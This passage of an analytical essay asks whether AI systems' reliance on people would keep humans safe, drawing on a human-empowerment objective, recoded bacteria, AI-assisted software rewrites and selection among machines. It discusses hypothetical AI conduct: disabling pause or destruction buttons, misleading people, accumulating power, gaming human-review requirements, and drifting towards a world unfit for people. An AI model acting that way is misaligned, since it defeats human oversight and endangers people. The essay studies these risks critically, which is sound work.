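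People's safety would then depend on how hard it was to separate their claims from those of AI systems. For example, people's shares in companies that AI systems also own might be harder to single out than land on a register that lists only human owners. AI systems that could rewrite the law together could still find a way to separate the claims.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* agrees with Hanson that law matters more than shared tastes, but argues that an AI that wanted what is good for us would be far better still. The post compares what a person gains by trading with the world economy to what she would gain if that economy wanted above all to please her.

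### Making human power the goal

Developers could try to give an AI a terminal goal of preserving people's power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula for this goal. Their AI tries to keep people able to achieve many different things they might want, rather than trying to discover what they do want. Its reason to leave them choices therefore wouldn't fade as it learned their preferences.

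The formula builds up in steps.

1. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability *C* that a person would achieve it, with a discount for delay.
2. It squares these numbers, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. The result is the person's power *I*, in bits. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has 3 bits. Someone with a 50 per cent chance at each of four goals has 0 bits, the same as a person with one certain option, because squaring favours reliable choices.
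3. It combines everyone's power into a total, P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where ξ sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power.
4. It then prefers actions that keep this total high over time.

If two people have 3 bits of power each and ξ = 1, the total is 2 bits. If one of them rises to 20 bits while the other falls to 1, the total drops to about 1 bit. The AI would therefore have little reason to make a few people very powerful at the expense of the rest.

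Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would do in several simple situations. It would offer a person only as many options as they could handle. If people gave the wrong command one time in ten, it would ask them to confirm once before doing something irreversible. It would generally let people pause it. But in most of the cases Heitzig and Potham consider, it would disable a button that could destroy it, because its destruction would permanently take away the power its help gave people.

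The AI might also disable its pause button if people would lose too much power while the AI was off. So the more people relied on the AI, the more likely it would be to prevent them from stopping it. Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing this reliance by making the AI assume a small chance that it will one day start acting at random or even against human power. They also expect that the AI might mislead people about one another's behaviour if this helped them cooperate, and that it might gain more power for itself than it gave to anyone.

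The formula can also give an AI bad incentives about how many people exist. Heitzig and Potham treat the set of people as fixed, and warn that questions about population and about who counts as human will arise. In the example with two people who have 3 bits each, removing one of them from the sum raises the total from 2 bits to 3, so an AI that counted only the living would score better with fewer people. If it kept counting the dead as people with no power, one death would instead lower the total to about −0.2 bits. That would discourage killing, but the AI would still have a reason to discourage births, since each new person with limited power lowers the total.

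Heitzig and Potham have tested these ideas only in simplified mathematical models, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. Carey's objection is especially strong here, because an AI with an error in this goal might also have disabled the button that could destroy it. A better formula could fix some of these faults, but developers would still have to train an AI that pursued it. Salib and Goldstein note that nobody yet knows how to reliably give AI systems the goals people want, and supporters of making humans load-bearing wanted insurance in case developers failed to do this.

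## Where does the comparison with biology fail under strong optimisation?

Natural selection can work only with the mutations that happen to arise, and each change has to leave an organism that can survive and compete. These limits help explain why essential parts last so long. A company or an AI system trying to do without people would have more freedom, because it could plan several steps ahead and accept short-term losses for long-term gains. It could also apply more optimisation pressure by searching faster and more widely for arrangements that score better on its measure of success.

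### Rewriting the genetic code

The genetic code shows how much difference planning makes. The code, which Crick called a frozen accident, has stayed nearly the same for billions of years, but engineers have now removed parts of it from *E. coli*.

Most amino acids have more than one codon, and serine has six. *Total synthesis of Escherichia coli with a recoded genome* (2019) describes a strain that builds its proteins with 61 codons instead of 64. Fredens, Wang and colleagues removed two of the serine codons and one of the three codons that mark the end of a protein, replacing every copy with another codon of the same meaning. This took 18,214 changes.

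A normal *E. coli* dies without the gene *serT*, which codes for the only molecule that reads the codon TCA. The team replaced every TCA in the genome with another codon, so the cell no longer needed *serT* and they could delete it. Evolution would be very unlikely to do this, because most of the swaps don't benefit the cell and *serT* stays essential until nearly all of them are in place. Even if each of the 18,214 sites independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of having already changed, the chance that all of them had changed would be only about one in 80 million.

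The team designed the new genome on a computer, built it in 37 fragments and put these into seven separate strains, which they then combined. They had tested their rule for choosing replacements on just 83 of the target codons, yet it failed at only seven positions in the whole genome. The project took two years, according to the South China Morning Post. In a rich medium at 37°C, the new strain took 1.6 times as long to double as its parent strain. *Synthetic genomes unveil the effects of synonymous recoding* (Nyerges, Chiappino-Pepe and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger slowdown, with doubling times 73 to 153 per cent longer depending on the conditions.

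In 2025 the same laboratory announced Syn57, a strain that uses only 57 codons. It required more than 101,000 changes, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life*. The New York Times (2025) reported that Syn57 takes four hours to double, compared with one hour for ordinary *E. coli*. With unlimited food, ordinary cells would double 24 times in a day and Syn57 six times, so if the two started in equal numbers, there would be about 260,000 ordinary cells for each Syn57 cell. Syn57 survives because the researchers keep faster-growing competitors away from it.

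So planners could reach an arrangement that natural selection would have eliminated on the way. But the change was narrow, because the strains only stopped using some codons, while the remaining codons kept their meanings and the proteins stayed almost the same. The organism that resulted after six more years of work was also much weaker, though the researchers are now trying to speed up its growth.

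### Removing an amino acid with AI

AI has since helped biologists change the proteins themselves. Scientific American's *Scientists used AI to rewrite part of life’s alphabet* describes a 2026 study that tried to remove the amino acid isoleucine from the ribosome of *E. coli*. When the team simply replaced isoleucine with one of two similar amino acids in 39 important genes, the bacteria's fitness fell to about 40 per cent of normal.

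The team then used AI models trained on protein sequences to generate less obvious changes, and other models to check that the redesigned proteins would fold and fit together. For one protein, the AI-generated design included eight extra changes to make up for the loss of two isoleucines. Random mutation could produce such a combination one step at a time if each step were harmless, but would almost never produce all eight changes at once.

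In the final strain, Ec19, 21 of the 52 ribosomal proteins contain no isoleucine. Its fitness is above 90 per cent of normal, and it kept the changes for 450 generations. But the team removed only 382 isoleucines, and more than 81,000 remain in the cell's other proteins. Columbia Magazine's *Could Life Be Made Simpler?* reports that the team is now planning a version of *E. coli* with no isoleucine at all.

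Glutamine may be even easier to remove than isoleucine. *Folding without glutamine* (Garciarrubio, Ramos-Cerrillo et al., 2026) used AI to replace every glutamine in 4,148 *E. coli* proteins, and then predicted the proteins' shapes. About 85.5 per cent were close to the natural shape, compared with 85.9 per cent when the same software modelled the unaltered proteins. One glutamine-free protein also worked in living bacteria. The researchers stress that a protein can fold correctly and still not work, so they haven't shown that a cell could live without glutamine.

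### When replacing old software became cheap

Old software often lasts because replacing it costs more than keeping it. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls that in 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. Programmers who rewrite a product spend months rebuilding what they already had. *What's in a codebase?* points out that the old code is usually the most faithful description of what the product does, so they also risk losing details that weren't recorded anywhere else.

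AI has greatly reduced this protection. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Bun kept crashing and leaking memory, partly because of how its programming language, Zig, handles memory. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at least two others reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. At list prices, the AI cost about $165,000.

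Sumner estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers a year. If each cost $250,000, AI made it about four and a half times cheaper but 33 times faster. The time mattered more than the money, because the engineers couldn't have fixed bugs or added features during that year. Sumner says they would never have done it by hand. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his employer benefits from the story.

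Other companies report similar savings. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that GitHub couldn't have afforded to rewrite its 800,000 lines before AI agents. According to Engineer's Codex, the AI cost about $120,000, and the project took three and a half months instead of the year or two a whole team would have needed.

When replacement gets cheaper, a part can suddenly lose its protection. Suppose an old program wastes $100,000 a year and its owner plans five years ahead. Replacing it would save $500,000 over that time, so the owner would keep it if a rewrite cost $750,000 but replace it if the price fell to $165,000, even though the program is no worse than before and just as many other programs rely on it.

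Many human jobs are protected in this way because companies have built their forms, meetings and software around people, and changing them is expensive. If AI could redesign a company as cheaply as it translated Bun, most of that protection would disappear.

But Bun was unusually easy to replace, because it came with more than a million automatic checks that worked whatever language the program was written in. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI can modernise a system of several million lines in months. It was responding to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines in a month. Sumner's project went faster than that goal, but a government or bank whose old system has few tests would find it much harder to know whether the new one worked, and a hospital can't run a thousand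 trial versions of itself overnight.

### Looking for the bottleneck

A planner can find a bottleneck and work on nothing else, whereas mutations don't arise more often where an organism most needs them. If one mutation in 1,000 affects the step that limits the organism's growth, the other 999 affect something else. A mutation that relieves the bottleneck may spread quickly, but it has to arise first.

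When part of their new genome wouldn't go into the cell, Fredens and colleagues read the DNA of several surviving cells and counted how often each codon had changed. In one fragment of about 100,000 letters, they traced the problem to a single codon, the fourth in an essential gene. They solved it by using a different replacement for that codon and repairing a nearby pair of overlapping genes.

Human steps in an automated process are even easier to find. Suppose a company handles each order in 20 steps. AI does 19 of them in a minute each, and a person takes a day to approve the order. The approval accounts for almost 99 per cent of the total time. Making the AI twice as fast would save less than ten minutes, so anyone who wanted to speed up the process would look at the approval first.

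In biology, a part that limits everything else is usually safe because changes to it do so much harm. A planner, however, may choose to replace such a part next because it limits everything else. For this reason, the firms in Restrepo's model eventually automate all bottleneck work, and an AI company has a reason to replace users who approve requests one at a time.

### Keeping only what somebody checks

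A law could make the human step compulsory, but the company would still choose how to comply. An optimiser will meet a requirement as cheaply as it can, dropping any expense that doesn't affect whether it passes. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

Suppose a careful human review costs $50 and a signature without a review costs $1. A company whose AI sends out 10,000 decisions a day would save $490,000 a day by skipping the reviews. If a regulator inspects one decision in 1,000, the company loses money by doing this only if the fine for each skipped review it catches is more than $49,000. With a smaller fine, competition would push the company towards signing without review, as banks did in foreclosures.

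Better inspections would help, but an optimiser can learn to recognise them. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

A wider search also makes a measure less trustworthy. Suppose auditors score procedures for human review, and each score is the procedure's real quality plus a random error. Both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point. If a company tries 100 procedures and keeps the one with the best score, that procedure will score about 3.5 points above average, but only half of this will be real quality. If AI lets the company try a million procedures, the best will score about 6.9 points above average, and its score will overstate its quality by 3.4 points instead of 1.8.

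Real quality still improves in this example because the errors are random. But it can fall if the company finds ways to raise the score that cost less than good reviews, such as writing longer explanations for each approval. An AI with a strong incentive to pass would be good at finding these shortcuts.

Blind selection also tends to drop what is no longer needed, as when the RNA in the test tube lost the instructions for its coat. But that loss depended on a chance deletion, whereas a planner can read the rules in advance and work out what it will be able to drop.

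### Redesigns that fail in untested conditions

Engineers often don't know everything a part does. Fredens and colleagues had trouble changing five codons in the gene *yceQ*. Those codons overlap with DNA that controls an essential neighbouring gene. *yceQ* itself can take large insertions without killing the cell, and it may not produce a protein at all, so an engineer working from a list of the cell's important genes would have thought it safe to alter.

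Testing parts one at a time can also miss interactions between them. Each change the AI suggested for Ec19 passed its own test, but the cells died when the researchers combined the changes. Nyerges and colleagues, who are building a different 57-codon genome, estimated that each stretch of about 50,000 letters contained one lethal problem and several less serious ones. Swapping codons had accidentally created new start signals for reading DNA, so the cells read stretches they would normally ignore.

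The Bun rewrite passed all its tests but introduced 19 known faults. One affected a tool that updates a web page while a programmer works on it. The translation put a necessary instruction inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the tool worked in the developers' test version but failed for some users.

People may be doing similar unrecorded work. A clerk who enters invoices might also be the only person who notices when a supplier is in trouble. A careful AI would know this was possible, so it would have a reason to remove people slowly, or to leave them where they are until it understood what they did.

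This reason weakens with practice. Hidden functions make a part slower and more expensive to replace, but not impossible. Sumner's team fixed all 19 faults, and the Ec19 researchers found the fatal combination by adding the changes in small batches until the cells stopped growing. GitHub replaced its program one component at a time, releasing 135 versions, so it avoided the risk of switching everything at once.

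### Keeping people as insurance

A planner can value something it doesn't need yet, unlike the natural selection that let the vitamin C gene decay. An AI could foresee an emergency in which it would need people and keep them for it, so the comparison with biology may be too pessimistic in this respect.

Insurance is worth buying if the chance of needing it, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, is greater than its cost. Suppose an AI runs a power grid with repair robots, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the robots all fail in a way only people could fix. Without people, the loss would be $1 billion. It would then be worth spending up to $20 million a year on human repair crews, enough for 200 people at $100,000 each.

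If the AI had a second kind of robot that failed independently of the first, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 0.04 per cent. The crews would then be worth $400,000 a year, enough to pay four people. Other backups might be cheaper still. A company can keep an old version of its software for almost nothing, but people on standby need food and housing.

The argument is stronger if an AI expects a very long and valuable future. By Yudkowsky's figures, an AI that left Earth its sunlight would give up about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. That would be worthwhile if the AI thought there was even a one in a billion chance that losing humanity would ruin everything it wanted, and if no smaller sacrifice gave the same protection. But a small colony, as in the caretaker scenario, might protect the AI nearly as well.

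### When planners compete

Individual companies can plan ahead even though nobody plans the economy as a whole. If two firms make the same product, the one that spends less on insurance can usually grow faster until a disaster happens. Suppose it grows two percentage points a year faster but has a 2 per cent chance each year of a disaster that would destroy it. It has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving 35 years, and if it does, it will be about twice the size of its cautious rival. Investors may have abandoned the cautious firm by then, even if its caution was sensible.

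Competition can also protect existing arrangements, because a firm has to stay in business while it changes. Sumner thought it unrealistic for Bun to spend a year on a rewrite that brought users no improvements. GitHub's 135 releases all had to work, much as each step in evolution has to leave an organism that can survive. But the faster AI can make a change, the less time a firm has to spend in a weakened state, and Bun could manage 11 days without improvements.

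So firms that plan ahead but compete in a market could remove people deliberately, as a designer can, and also fail to maintain backups, as natural selection does. Regulation could prevent this by making every firm pay for the same precautions, just as banking rules require all banks to hold reserves against losses. Firms in countries without such rules would still have an advantage, at least until something went wrong.

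### Would selection among machines remove people anyway?

Remmelt Ellen, who works on AI safety, thinks competition of this kind would eventually kill everyone, even if the first advanced AI systems cared about people. He developed the argument, called substrate-needs convergence, with his mentor Forrest Landry. It concerns machines that can learn, make their own parts and survive without human help.

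1. Machines and living things need different physical conditions. People need clean air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and machines don't.
2. Machines whose parts change their surroundings in ways that help those parts last, or help more of them get made, will become more common. This is natural selection, and it doesn't require any machine to want it.
3. The machines could try to stop this by monitoring their own effects and correcting the harmful ones. But they can measure and predict only a small share of those effects, while selection can act on all of them.
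4. Over time, the machines will therefore make the world better for machines, until it is no longer fit for people.

Mitchell Porter, who has debated this with Ellen, accepts that the pressure exists but doubts that it must prevail. His counterexample is India, where most Hindus have refused for thousands of years to eat cattle, although they could. An AI could similarly have an instinct against pollution, and a society of AIs could have a culture that forbade exploiting people. Porter also suggests that very capable AIs could stay stable for extremely long periods by using many safeguards that would all have to fail at once.

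Ellen answers that a few thousand years is a very short time in evolution, and that cattle and people need much the same environment and benefit from each other. Restraint among machines would have to be nearly universal, because the few that lacked it could keep growing. He thinks redundant safeguards work in systems such as aircraft, where engineers know what they have to keep safe. A learning machine keeps changing in ways the designers of its safeguards couldn't anticipate.

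The third step is the weakest. A controller can keep one thing steady without tracking everything. A thermostat keeps a room warm without following every air molecule. Machines protecting people might only need to watch a few conditions, such as the temperature and what is in the air and water, and stop whatever was changing them. Porter makes the related point that control might succeed for some minds in some worlds and fail in others. To show that control must always fail, Ellen would need to prove more than that there are many effects to control.

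Copying errors needn't be a problem either. Machines can compare several copies of their instructions and repair any differences, which makes accidental mutation far rarer than in living things. But this wouldn't prevent changes that come from learning. If each generation reinterprets a value slightly, it could drift a long way without any copying errors. Porter's safeguards would be least effective against this part of Ellen's case.

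Both men's positions count against relying on AI's dependence on people to protect them. Ellen says that once AI no longer needs people for things like electricity, nothing about its exchange with them would stop it from killing them. Porter hopes instead that AIs will value people and build a culture around protecting them. Even that might not keep people in charge, just as Hindu tradition saves many cows from slaughter without giving them any say in how India is run.
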